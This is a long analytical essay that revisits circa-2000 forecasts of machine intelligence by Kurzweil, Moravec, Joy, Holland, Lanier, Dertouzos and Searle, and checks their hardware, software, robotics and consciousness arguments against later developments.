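Moravec predicted later dates than his doubling times implied. He reported that computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At the 12-month rate his target was 17 years away, yet he predicted only that home computers would reach it "before 2030". In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". Yearly doubling would have closed it in 20 years. A year later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) shortened his estimate to two or three decades and called the brain estimate a "risky extrapolation".

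Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much on imitating one person when millions of real people were available.

Kurzweil used the same price and estimated a date of about 2023. He assumed that the calculations in a neural network, a program loosely modeled on connected neurons, would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones, which he thought would bring the date forward by about six years. He expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of the brain's processing power by 2010.

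### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's confidence in rapid doubling came from his law of accelerating returns. For evidence, he plotted how much computing speed $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and a sixth technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over.

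On a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. In the formula he fitted to the data, the doubling time shrinks further, from about 14 months in 2000 to about 11 months in 2023.

Kurzweil explained the curve with a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use computers to design better ones. Both therefore grow exponentially. He then added spending on computers, N, which was itself growing exponentially, so that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. With this addition, the rate of exponential growth also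 rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. The formula at the end of his derivation is wrong because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the correct solution to his equations is a double exponential.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computing adds the same amount of useful knowledge no matter how advanced the technology is. If improvements instead became harder to find, so that knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, V would grow only with the square of time, rather than exponentially, without the rise in spending. The historical curve fits Kurzweil's assumption, but that doesn't mean the assumption will keep holding.

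In *Postscript Re*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by picking data points that fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could do the same with space travel by plotting Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failed missions to Mars, then predicting that exploration would wind down. Lanier did not think that prediction was sound, but he thought Kurzweil's method was essentially similar.

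Lanier also argued that real exponential trends stop. Dinosaurs probably grew larger in an arms race, he said, and someone extending that trend might have predicted descendants as big as the universe. In the 1960s, someone could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the civil rights movement and found moral progress accelerating toward a climax in about 1969. Lanier remembered how depressed people were when it never came.

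Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that adding more machines to his graphs made the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculator from 1901 gave better value than a computer from 2001. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off, and that approaching the limit pushes engineers to look for a replacement. He thought the comparison to dinosaurs was poor because a larger body is not always an advantage, while more computing for the same money always is.

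Kurzweil had the stronger argument about the history of computing. Speed per dollar is a single quantity that anyone can check, and it rose so far over the century that no choice of machines could have produced the trend. Moravec's graph of 150 computers shows the same upward curve. Lanier's criticism applies much better to another of Kurzweil's graphs, which ran from the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals first appeared, to modern technology. Somebody had to choose the milestones on that graph, and no common unit measures them. Lanier was also right that a clear trend in the past does not guarantee that a sixth technology will arrive, or that it will arrive on time.

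### Joy and molecular electronics

Joy's forecast depended on molecular electronics arriving in time. He wrote in *Wired* that physicists had persuaded him after 1989 that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Hasslacher and Mark Reed, an electrical engineer, convinced him that molecular circuits could keep up the pace of Moore's law for another 30 years. He had previously expected it to reach its limit in about 2010. Joy expected the field to mature quickly and become "enormously lucrative" within the decade.

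Joy did not calculate the brain's power himself. He expected computers to perform about 10^15 operations per second by 2030, which was more than Moravec thought his robots would need but well short of what Kurzweil thought a full copy of a brain would require.

Moravec thought the industry could keep improving chips without molecular computers. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometers wide, engineers had predicted that progress would end. They predicted it again in 1996, when the smallest features were approaching 0.1 micrometers. The first time, solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them once they were needed. Moravec expected existing methods to last another decade. After that, he thought, chips would increasingly use components that exploit the wave behavior of electrons, and molecular computers would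 come too late to matter for the first humanlike robots.

### The hardware that arrived

Supercomputers reached both estimates of the brain's processing power, though slightly later than Kurzweil had forecast. He had cited IBM's Blue Gene project, which was supposed to deliver 10^15 calculations per second by 2005. No supercomputer reached that speed until 2008. Sequoia, a later Blue Gene machine, had a peak speed of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2012, two years after the date Kurzweil had forecast.

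Cheap computers improved more slowly than either man had assumed. In 1999 Moravec cited a $1,600 Apple iBook with more than 500 MIPS. A revised version of *Rise of the Robots* from the late 2000s lists a $1,099 MacBook with about 10,000 MIPS. Speed per dollar had risen about 29-fold, doubling every year and a half to two years.

Even so, by one measure, computers reached Moravec's processing target on time. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025, can perform about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, slightly more than 10^14. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the computer needed to run it. The release date matches the table's entry for a doubling every 18 months.

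A graphics card, however, is not the computer Moravec had in mind, because it reaches its top speed only when thousands of small processors do similar work at the same time. In 1992 Moravec had tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, built by Danny Hillis's company, and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, only twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. A conventional processor with 16 cores, running at 5 billion cycles a second and finishing three instructions per cycle, reaches 240,000 MIPS, about 400 times too few. The graphics card also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of what he thought a brain needed.

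In the peer commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen came close to predicting how computers would reach the target. He objected that a cheap machine need not be a general-purpose computer and suggested adding banks of reprogrammable chips to an ordinary desktop. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, and mentioned graphics hardware, but thought the advantage might be "fleeting". The advantage lasted because the calculations in neural networks divide easily among many processors.

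Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023 failed. That year, about 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips could together reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, but they cost about $600,000 at roughly $30,000 each. The 2025 graphics card falls short of his figure by a factor of about 190 for 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the 32-bit standard, but notes that AI training usually relies on faster, less precise arithmetic. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the card with 4-bit numbers and a method that skips some zeros. This 32-fold gain resembles the hundredfold saving Kurzweil expected from neural-network calculations, but the card still reaches only about a sixth of his target.

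His most distinctive claim, that doubling times would keep shrinking, was also wrong. The research group Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. In an earlier study of graphics chips, it found a doubling time of 2.46 years, or 2.07 for chips used in machine learning. At 1.7 years per doubling, an error of a factor of a thousand in the brain estimate would mean a delay of 17 years instead of Kurzweil's nine, and a factor of a billion would mean about half a century. At the same rate, a card like the one from 2025 would reach his target in about 2029 with the least precise arithmetic, or about 2038 with 32-bit numbers.

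The millionfold increase Joy predicted is closer to being on schedule. The graphics card is about 100,000 times as fast as a 1,000-MIPS desktop from 2000, and the remaining tenfold gain would take until late 2030 at the recent rate.

Molecular electronics played no part in these gains. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes them to higher transistor counts, other improvements in semiconductor manufacturing, and chips designed specially for AI. The transistors are still silicon, and manufacturers still pattern them with light. Moravec was therefore right that the industry could do without molecular electronics, although the electron-wave components he expected did not replace conventional transistors either. Kurzweil's sixth technology has arrived only in part. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers but still build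 almost all the transistors that do the calculating in a single layer.

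## Whether faster computers would bring intelligence

A faster computer running the same program only gives the same answer sooner. For the second premise to hold, someone has to find programs that use the extra speed to produce intelligence, and computer scientists disagreed about this more than about any other part of the argument. At Stanford, Linksvayer heard Kurzweil and Moravec say they expected machine intelligence soon, while Holland and Koza expected it to take much longer.

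Kurzweil planned to copy the brain, and Moravec planned to improve commercial robots step by step. Koza took a third route, breeding programs by artificial selection, though he thought breeding a mind would take far more computing power than anyone had.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil never claimed that fast hardware would be enough. In a 2001 reply to Lanier, he expected the software to take until about 2030, roughly ten years longer than the hardware. He proposed basing the software on the brain. Researchers would scan its several hundred regions, model the neurons and connections in each, work out how each region transforms signals, and write programs that do the same. He thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for producing detailed models of all the regions.

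His best example was Lloyd Watts's software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. A speech recognizer that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier recognizers could not do.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple. He estimated that the human genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while describing the brain's wiring would take about a million times as much. The genes must therefore specify a process that starts with partly random connections and organizes them as a person encounters the world. This makes a compact design for a mind plausible, but it also means that much of what an adult brain contains comes from experience, so a machine built to the same design would still have a great deal to learn.

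Brain research has gone more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Watts's company, Audience, later sold noise-suppression chips for mobile phones. The European Union's Human Brain Project, whose founders had hoped to simulate a human brain, ended in 2023 without doing so. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Today's AI systems use a general idea from neuroscience, simple units that adjust their connections, but nobody built them by modeling the brain region by region.

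### Moravec's robots

Moravec told the Stanford audience, in the talk transcribed by organism.earth, that people had wanted mechanical servants since at least the 1920s. Factory vehicles of the 1960s followed wires buried in the floor. Those of the 1980s used wall markers or specially programmed routes, and a specialist had to install them. Robotic cleaning machines failed because they also needed a specialist for every new room, and it was much cheaper to pay someone the minimum wage to push a machine around.

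He thought that 1,000 MIPS would solve this problem, because a robot could then map its surroundings in three dimensions about once a second. Research robots with two-dimensional maps got lost or stuck about once a day. He estimated that three-dimensional maps would stretch this to months, which was probably good enough for a first range of products. He made three forecasts:

- By about 2005, factory vehicles would learn a route when an ordinary worker led them along it, and hundreds of thousands would eventually be in use.
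- Before 2010, a robot vacuum cleaner would explore a house by itself, build a map, and return to a docking station to recharge and empty its dust.
- Perhaps as early as 2010, a "universal robot" with arms would do many different chores, each with its own application program.

The universal robot was the first of his four generations of robots. His book extends the animal comparison beyond the lizard and the mouse to a monkey and a human.

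| Level | Expected | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | Runs a program for each chore |
| Mouse | 2020 | Learns from good and bad results which way of doing a step works best |
| Monkey | 2030 | Rehearses actions in a simulation of the world and the people in it |
| Human | 2040 | Reasons abstractly and checks its conclusions in the simulation |

The monkey-level robot would know that its owner liked to watch *The X-Files* and could hold a simple conversation about its plans for the day. It would understand nothing about the world outside the house.

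The factory vehicles arrived a few years late. Moravec cofounded a company, Seegrid, in 2003, and by the end of the decade it was selling trucks that map a warehouse with cameras and learn a route from a worker. Mobile robots spread by the hundreds of thousands, but mainly through methods other than his. Amazon, which had a million warehouse robots by 2025, built its fleet around machines that navigate by reading floor markers.

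Moravec's forecast for vacuum cleaners was also fairly close. The Roomba, which iRobot introduced in 2002, had no map and bounced around the room. The Neato XV-11, which mapped rooms with a laser, went on sale in 2010. In 2018, eight years after Moravec's deadline, iRobot combined a map with a docking station that emptied the robot's dustbin.

Moravec's universal robot did not become a product. In 2010 the robotics company Willow Garage began selling the PR2, which looked a lot like his sketch, with two arms on a body that slid up and down above a wheeled base. It cost $400,000, and one that Berkeley researchers programmed to fold towels took more than 20 minutes per towel.

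Moravec expected the profits from robot vacuum cleaners to pay for robots with arms. iRobot sold tens of millions of vacuum cleaners, but it had never sold a household robot with an arm when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Robots for general housework have only begun to reach homes. The company 1X started taking orders for one in October 2025, at $20,000, and planned for people to guide it remotely through chores it had not learned.

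Moravec was most wrong about the order in which abilities would appear. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, built on a robot's simulation of the physical world. Instead, computers learned to prove theorems and discuss almost any subject while robots still struggled with the chores he had expected of machines with a lizard's intelligence.

### Breeding programs

Genetic programming works by repeating a few steps:

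1. The computer generates a population of random programs.
2. It runs each program and scores how well it does the job.
3. It makes new programs from the better ones, mostly by swapping parts between pairs and sometimes by changing a part at random.
4. It returns to step 2 with the new population.

Koza measured the computing this took in a unit he called the "brain-second". According to Craig Kaplan's notes, published by the Ceptual Institute, he counted 10^12 connections in the brain, each able to process information in about a thousandth of a second, which makes a brain-second 10^15 operations. Koza reported that his experiments began to produce results comparable to human work when he could use one to three brain-seconds of computing on them. A 1,000-MIPS desktop would have needed 12 to 35 days for that, while his cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors could do a brain-second in under an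 hour.

The results were real inventions, though most were small. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) listed 76 of them, up from 36 in *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* several years earlier. One program rediscovered an electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917. Another run produced rules for tuning industrial controllers that beat the standard ones, and Koza and two colleagues patented them in 2005. Popular Science's *John Koza Has Built Invention Machine* (2006) describes an evolved lens system that outperformed a wide-field telescope eyepiece.

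Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria, such as improving on a patented invention, being publishable as a new scientific result, or performing respectably in a competition against people or programs written by people. The standard could be generous, since his list includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. It also omits the number of failed attempts. Still, Koza found that the number and complexity of the results broadly grew with computing power, so in his field faster computers did bring better results.

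More computing power would not necessarily have produced a mind. Koza needed a way to score each candidate, and circuit simulators could do this automatically for a filter or an amplifier. Nobody knew how to score a program's partial progress toward a mind. Holland raised this problem at Stanford, where, according to Slashdot's contributor, he said that the right score and the right training environment are often unclear, for example when someone wants to evolve an ecosystem.

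Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, also doubted that evolving software would lead to intelligence. He enjoyed the research, but after more than a decade it had not improved software in general. He thought evolution was brilliant at refining a design but bad at strategy, since it had produced marvelous feet, fins and paws but never the wheel. Kurzweil replied that some proteins form small wheel-like structures, and that evolution had produced wheels indirectly by producing people. But he agreed that a huge evolutionary program would get stuck on designs that no small change could improve, and he did not expect it to reach human intelligence by itself.

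AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a different form of this method. It also keeps the better programs and varies them, but a language model proposes the changes, which makes them far better than random ones. The system has found new algorithms, including a faster way to multiply certain small matrices. It still needs an automatic way to score candidate programs.

### Holland's lizard

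Holland told the audience that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". Kurzweil had said in his talk that something like Moore's law applied to software, and Linksvayer was eager to hear why. When Holland asked him, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Holland also asked Joy, who had written much of an operating system, how much such systems had improved in thirty years. Joy answered that "the function of an operating system is fixed".

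Operating systems were a convenient example for Holland, because some other software had improved faster than hardware. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that the time computers took to solve a production-planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000, which is equivalent to the algorithms doubling in speed every year. Neural networks later improved at a similar pace. Researchers at OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition network to a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Holland was right that software has no general law of doubling, but wrong if he meant that software could not improve as fast as hardware.

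He also argued from games. Go uses a board of 19 by 19 lines and has vastly more possible positions than chess. Slashdot's contributor recorded the ratio as about 10^30, but it is closer to 10^125. Going from 19 lines to 20 adds 39 points, each of which can hold a black stone, a white stone or nothing, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18. A computer that doubled in speed every 18 months would need more than 90 years to make up for that increase.

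This is a good argument against solving Go by examining every position, but a program can play well without doing so. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. DeepMind had trained neural networks on millions of positions from human games and then on games the program played against itself. The networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was ahead, so the program could skip almost all other positions. In an earlier match, AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

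Holland's other comparison held up better. According to Kaplan's notes, Holland thought a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess or Go player does. A computer beat a top Go player in 2016, but ten years later no robot can survive alone in a desert for a season, finding its own energy and avoiding predators. Robots now walk and run well over rough ground, so the remaining difficulty is coping with surroundings that nobody has prepared for them. Moravec would have agreed with Holland's ranking, since he had written in 1988 that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. The two men disagreed about how quickly engineers could close the gap, and Holland was closer to the truth.

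Holland blamed the lack of a good theory of intelligence. He compared the field to fusion power, where five decades and billions of dollars had achieved little because the theory was inadequate. He thought thirty-year predictions had always been wrong unless they had a strong theory behind them. He expected intelligent machines eventually, but not by 2100. That now looks like the speakers' worst forecast about machine intelligence. Within about 25 years, AI systems reached expert level in many kinds of intellectual work without the theory he had said was missing.

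### Lanier's brittle software

Lanier explained in more detail why software lagged behind. He called the problem "brittleness" and wrote, "Software breaks before it bends." A chair with one loose screw will usually hold a person, but one wrong character can stop a program from running.

Brittleness gets worse as programs grow. Once other software depends on an old component, nobody can change it without breaking something. Old code therefore accumulates, and programmers spend more and more time on small incompatibilities between pieces written by different people. Planning ahead would help, but it is slow and expensive, and Lanier thought Moore's law made companies hurry to release new versions.

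His example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 it took about an hour. By 2000, on a much faster laptop, it had to run overnight. He said this was mainly because the work often grows faster than the amount of data and because the parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of hard disks, for instance, had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read them. If a disk holds 100 times as much but the connection is only 10 times as fast, reading the whole disk takes 10 times as long.

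A job can take longer even on a faster computer if the work grows faster than the computer's speed. If a program has to compare every file with every other file, doubling the number of files roughly quadruples the comparisons. After the number of files and the computer's speed have both doubled ten times, the computer is about 1,000 times as fast but has about a million times as many comparisons to make, so the job takes about 1,000 times as long.

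Lanier also disagreed with colleagues who hoped that one fast-changing part of a system would transform the rest. He imagined a neural network running on the operating system Linux until it grew big and fast enough to have an insight and rewrite Linux. He did not believe this would happen, because in every example he knew, a layer that changes fast cannot change very far. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a Java applet, a small program inside a web page, but it would look much like other applets.

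In *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2001 profile of Lanier, Cave reports that Lanier spent much of his twenties trying and failing to make software that was not brittle. Cave writes that, in Lanier's view, code will never catch up with processing power. Lanier's own essay is more qualified, saying that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". If hardware improved for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, he expected almost everyone alive to be occupied with maintaining computers, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks".

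Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He said software felt slow because users kept demanding more from it, and that they could have had instant responses if they had given up new functions. He added that the programs that land airplanes and monitor hospital patients were complex and hardly ever failed. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognizer knew 1,000 words and required a pause between them. By 2001, a $50 one knew 100,000 words and understood continuous speech.

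Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. His evidence was that three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. But this estimate also supports Lanier's argument. Over thirty years, programmers would become 32 times as productive, while hardware that doubles in power every year would become about a billion times as powerful, a gap too large for ordinary programming to have closed.

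Kurzweil's stronger reply was that intelligence could come from methods other than ordinary programming. In his work on pattern recognition, he used neural networks, genetic algorithms and Markov models, which describe sequences by how likely each step is to follow the last. Systems built with these methods organize themselves from data and can behave in complicated ways that their designers never specified. He argued that such systems could therefore become more complex without becoming more brittle.

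Lanier was often right about ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with 21 pieces of data where its program was written for 20, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. But his indexing problem had a solution. Since 2005, Apple computers have updated their index whenever a file changes, so nobody has to wait overnight. Hardware improved greatly for another 25 years, but software developers still make up less than one percent of the world's population.

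Lanier's larger doubt, about whether computers could ever write their own software, has not held up. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These models are huge neural networks that mostly run on Linux and can modify the operating system underneath them, which is very close to the scenario he rejected. They also contradict his rule about layers. The chips and operating systems changed gradually, while the networks running on them went from writing barely coherent sentences to doing research mathematics in about ten years.

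Lanier had made an exception for unforeseen intellectual achievements. The most important of those that followed was probably the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Brittleness even proved useful, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is right. Developers could therefore train models on millions of attempts without asking a person to grade each one.

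### Speed and understanding

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought the argument from speed was a mistake. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he wrote that chips would not get smarter just because they got faster: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He did not consider the computer systems of the time intelligent, and he saw no critical technologies on the research horizon that would make them so.

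The comparison with arms is not quite accurate, because speed does improve the answers some programs give. A chess program, for example, usually plays better when it can examine more positions. But Dertouzos was right that speed had not given any program common sense.

*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* continued the argument in the same magazine. Kurzweil answered that machines were already getting smarter. He had recently talked with someone who spoke only German, while a computer translated each person's speech aloud into the other's language. The system was imperfect, but it would have been impossible a few years earlier. Dertouzos replied that his own laboratory was full of programs that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, as long as people kept to a narrow subject such as the weather or airline flights. He didn't call them intelligent, because to him intelligence meant the ability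 to reason with common sense. He wrote that nobody yet had grounds to say whether machines would achieve it, and that anyone who predicted either outcome was stating a belief.

That was a reasonable position for 2001, but Dertouzos was less accurate about what was already in sight. Researchers had published the main method for training neural networks with several layers in the 1980s, and by 2000 banks were using such networks to read handwritten checks. This method and these networks were the critical technologies, although few people in 2000 would have guessed it from their use in reading checks.

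Jim Davies, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, made a similar objection to Joy's essay in a letter to *Wired* (Davies 2000, *Letters to the Editor*). He pointed out that much of the most advanced AI research did not use the full power of existing computers. He thought the bottleneck was "our understanding of intelligence at a process level".

If he was right, a computer from 2000 could have run an intelligent program, had anyone known how to write it. When someone at the symposium asked Kurzweil and Moravec about this, both seemed to think that the machines of the day lacked the necessary storage and power. Linksvayer could understand the point about storage, but he wondered why an intelligent program could not just run very slowly on slow hardware.

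A 2024 experiment partly answered the question. A group called EXO Labs ran a small language model, with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a Windows 98 computer with a Pentium II processor. It produced roughly one word or part of a word every two minutes. So an old computer can run such a program, as Linksvayer suspected. But training the model took about 7 × 10^22 operations, which would have kept a 1,000-MIPS desktop busy for about two million years. Davies was right that the computers of 2000 had unused abilities, but wrong to treat computing power as secondary, because the methods that eventually worked needed enormous amounts of it to find the program.

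### Learning from examples

The music program that Hofstadter cited in his opening remarks owed little to fast hardware. The composer David Cope had written it on ordinary Macintosh computers. It broke a composer's scores into short fragments, analyzed how they followed one another, and recombined them into new pieces in the same style. According to Kaplan's notes, Hofstadter said that listeners had judged its music to be by human composers. At a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon, the audience heard one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by the program and one by a music professor. Most listeners took the program's piece for the real Bach and the professor's for the computer's.

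The result is weak evidence that machines were becoming creative on their own, since the program depended on Bach's music and on Cope's judgment about how to take it apart. But it showed how much a computer could get from examples of human work. Later AI systems also drew on such examples, on a vastly larger scale and with far less instruction from the programmer.

The change became obvious in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on 1.2 million labeled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The network won the field's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, and most of what had been missing was data and computing power. Language models then applied the same general approach to text. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word and adjusts its parameters when it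 is wrong. It learns a great deal about grammar, arithmetic and programming without being given the rules, because they help it predict.

Koza had evolved circuits with one to three brain-seconds of computing. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which is 300 million brain-seconds, or about ten years of a brain's activity. Koza was therefore right that something like a mind would need far more computing than his inventions had. Linksvayer had noted at the symposium that this was less of an obstacle than it sounded, because once a computer has learned to do something, anyone can copy the result, so the learning only has to happen once. Kurzweil made the same point there about his speech recognition software.

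Kurzweil and Moravec were right that much faster computers would lead to intelligent machines within a few decades, and Kurzweil's date of about 2030 for the software was the best of the speakers' estimates. Holland, Lanier and Davies were right that speed alone would not be enough. Most people on both sides assumed that someone would have to understand intelligence before building it. Kurzweil expected that understanding to come from studying the brain, and Holland expected it to come from better theory. But developers still cannot explain in detail how today's models do most of what they do.

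A few of the speakers came close to this route. Kurzweil used learning methods in his own products, and Moravec's mouse-level robot was supposed to learn from its successes and failures. Neither proposed training a general system on a large part of all human writing, although the web was already making that possible. No one was on the panel mainly as a machine-learning researcher. In a complaint on Slashdot, an anonymous commenter said that many people working on neural networks and machine learning had chosen their careers because they expected Moore's law to make intelligent machines possible in their lifetimes, and suggested "asking these guys what they think."

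## Whether machine successors would be conscious, and whether they would be our descendants

Suppose that by 2100 machines do all the work and no biological humans are left. If the machines are conscious and still care about some of what people valued, such as knowledge or kindness, someone might think of them as heirs, since parents expect their children to outlive them. If the machines experience nothing, humanity has died out and only its equipment is still running. Kurzweil and Moravec could describe the prospect hopefully because both expected conscious machines. But conscious machines might still have little in common with humans, so people also argued about whether they would be humanity's descendants.

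### Searle's review

John Searle, the philosopher who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books of April 8, 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, but objected that this had no bearing on whether they would be conscious, which is what Kurzweil meant by "spiritual".

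Searle started with Deep Blue, the chess computer. It followed possible moves about twelve levels deep, scored each final position on some 8,000 factors, and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle argued that Deep Blue had no idea it was playing chess, because its symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

Searle adapted his 1980 Chinese Room argument to chess. In the original, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a book of rules for handling the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. In the chess version, a man who doesn't know chess receives symbols that represent positions, looks them up in a book, and passes back symbols that represent moves. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside think he is a fine player. Searle concluded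 that since the man doesn't understand chess by following the program, no computer could understand it just by running the program either.

Searle then accused Kurzweil of confusing simulation with duplication. A computer can simulate every chemical step of digestion, but nobody expects it to digest a pizza. Likewise, he argued, a computer that simulates the brain processes behind consciousness produces a model of consciousness but no experience. He thought neural networks did not change this, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

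One could object that consciousness may be more like arithmetic than digestion, since a simulated adding machine really adds, while a simulated stomach digests nothing. Searle's answer relies on a distinction between features that exist whatever anyone thinks and features that depend on an observer. A piece of paper has its chemical properties in any case, but it is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. Searle thought computation also depends on an observer. A calculator's changing voltages amount to 2 + 2 = 4 only because people interpret them that way. Lanier made a similar point in his 2000 manifesto, where he doubted that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater.

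Searle made the same distinction about intelligence. He said he was more intelligent than his dog because he had mental abilities the dog lacked, whereas a chess computer was more intelligent than Kasparov only in the sense that it got better results for its users. He would have preferred to call the field "simulated cognition".

The argument works better for a calculator than for a robot. If a robot's map puts a staircase in the wrong place, the robot falls down the stairs whether or not anyone interprets the map. Its symbols are therefore connected to the world without an observer's help. But this does not show that the robot feels the fall, and Searle cared most about feeling.

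His own position was also more moderate than it sounds. He admitted that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, was not conscious. He saw no objection in principle to building a conscious machine out of something other than neurons, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. Engineers had built artificial hearts after learning how hearts work, and he thought they would have to learn how brains cause consciousness before building an artificial mind. He thought neurobiology was still at an early stage and that Moore's law could not advance it.

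### Kurzweil's and Moravec's replies

The New York Review of Books published Kurzweil's answer in its May 20 issue, together with a reply from Searle. Kurzweil said that Searle had attacked a caricature and had ignored his main thesis, the plan to reverse-engineer the brain. He also said the man in the Chinese Room was only the central processor of a much larger system, and wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." In his view, the understanding was spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make.

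Searle replied that the man does not understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer has no way to do so either. But Kurzweil had argued that a sufficiently complicated pattern of symbols might itself amount to understanding, and Searle assumed in his reply that it could not.

Kurzweil also rejected the choice between simulation and duplication, and had in mind instead a "functionally equivalent re-creation". A simulated stomach could not digest a pizza, he said, but a properly designed artificial stomach could. Searle answered that the phrase was ambiguous, because his pocket calculator was functionally equivalent to him in producing answers but not in producing the conscious thoughts he had while working them out. Searle had the stronger argument. An artificial stomach digests food because it does the necessary chemistry, so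 Kurzweil's example supports Searle's claim that a copy needs the right physical powers as well as the right program.

Moravec (1999) also wrote to the magazine, estimating in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* that a person following rules by hand would need about 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. People usually picture the Chinese Room as a clerk with a single book, so it seems obvious to them that nothing in the room understands Chinese. It is less obvious if they picture a mountain of paper whose symbols keep changing for longer than civilization has existed.

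Moravec tried to explain inner experience too. People attribute beliefs and feelings to one another, and a machine that could do this could also attribute them to itself. He thought that doing so would give the machine a mental life that did not depend on outside observers. Searle could answer that a symbol meaning "I am in pain" needs an interpreter, just as a symbol meaning "knight to f3" does.

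Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that if consciousness lies in a pattern that someone can read into a physical object, then with a strange enough interpretation someone could read it into the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this, but said the interpretations would be far too complicated for people to use, so any beings in the rock would never affect anyone. His view makes it easy to say that robots would be conscious, but it also makes their consciousness less of a comfort. If every rock already holds minds, the universe would still contain minds after humanity is gone, even without conscious machines.

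*RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software* (Angelica, July 2001) contains part of a longer reply by Kurzweil, who argued that Searle's reasoning would also deny understanding to the human brain. Neurons respond to chemical signals without understanding what they mean. Searle could answer that people know from their own experience that brains are conscious. But if a brain can be conscious even though none of its neurons understands anything, the lack of understanding in a computer's parts does not prove that the computer is unconscious.

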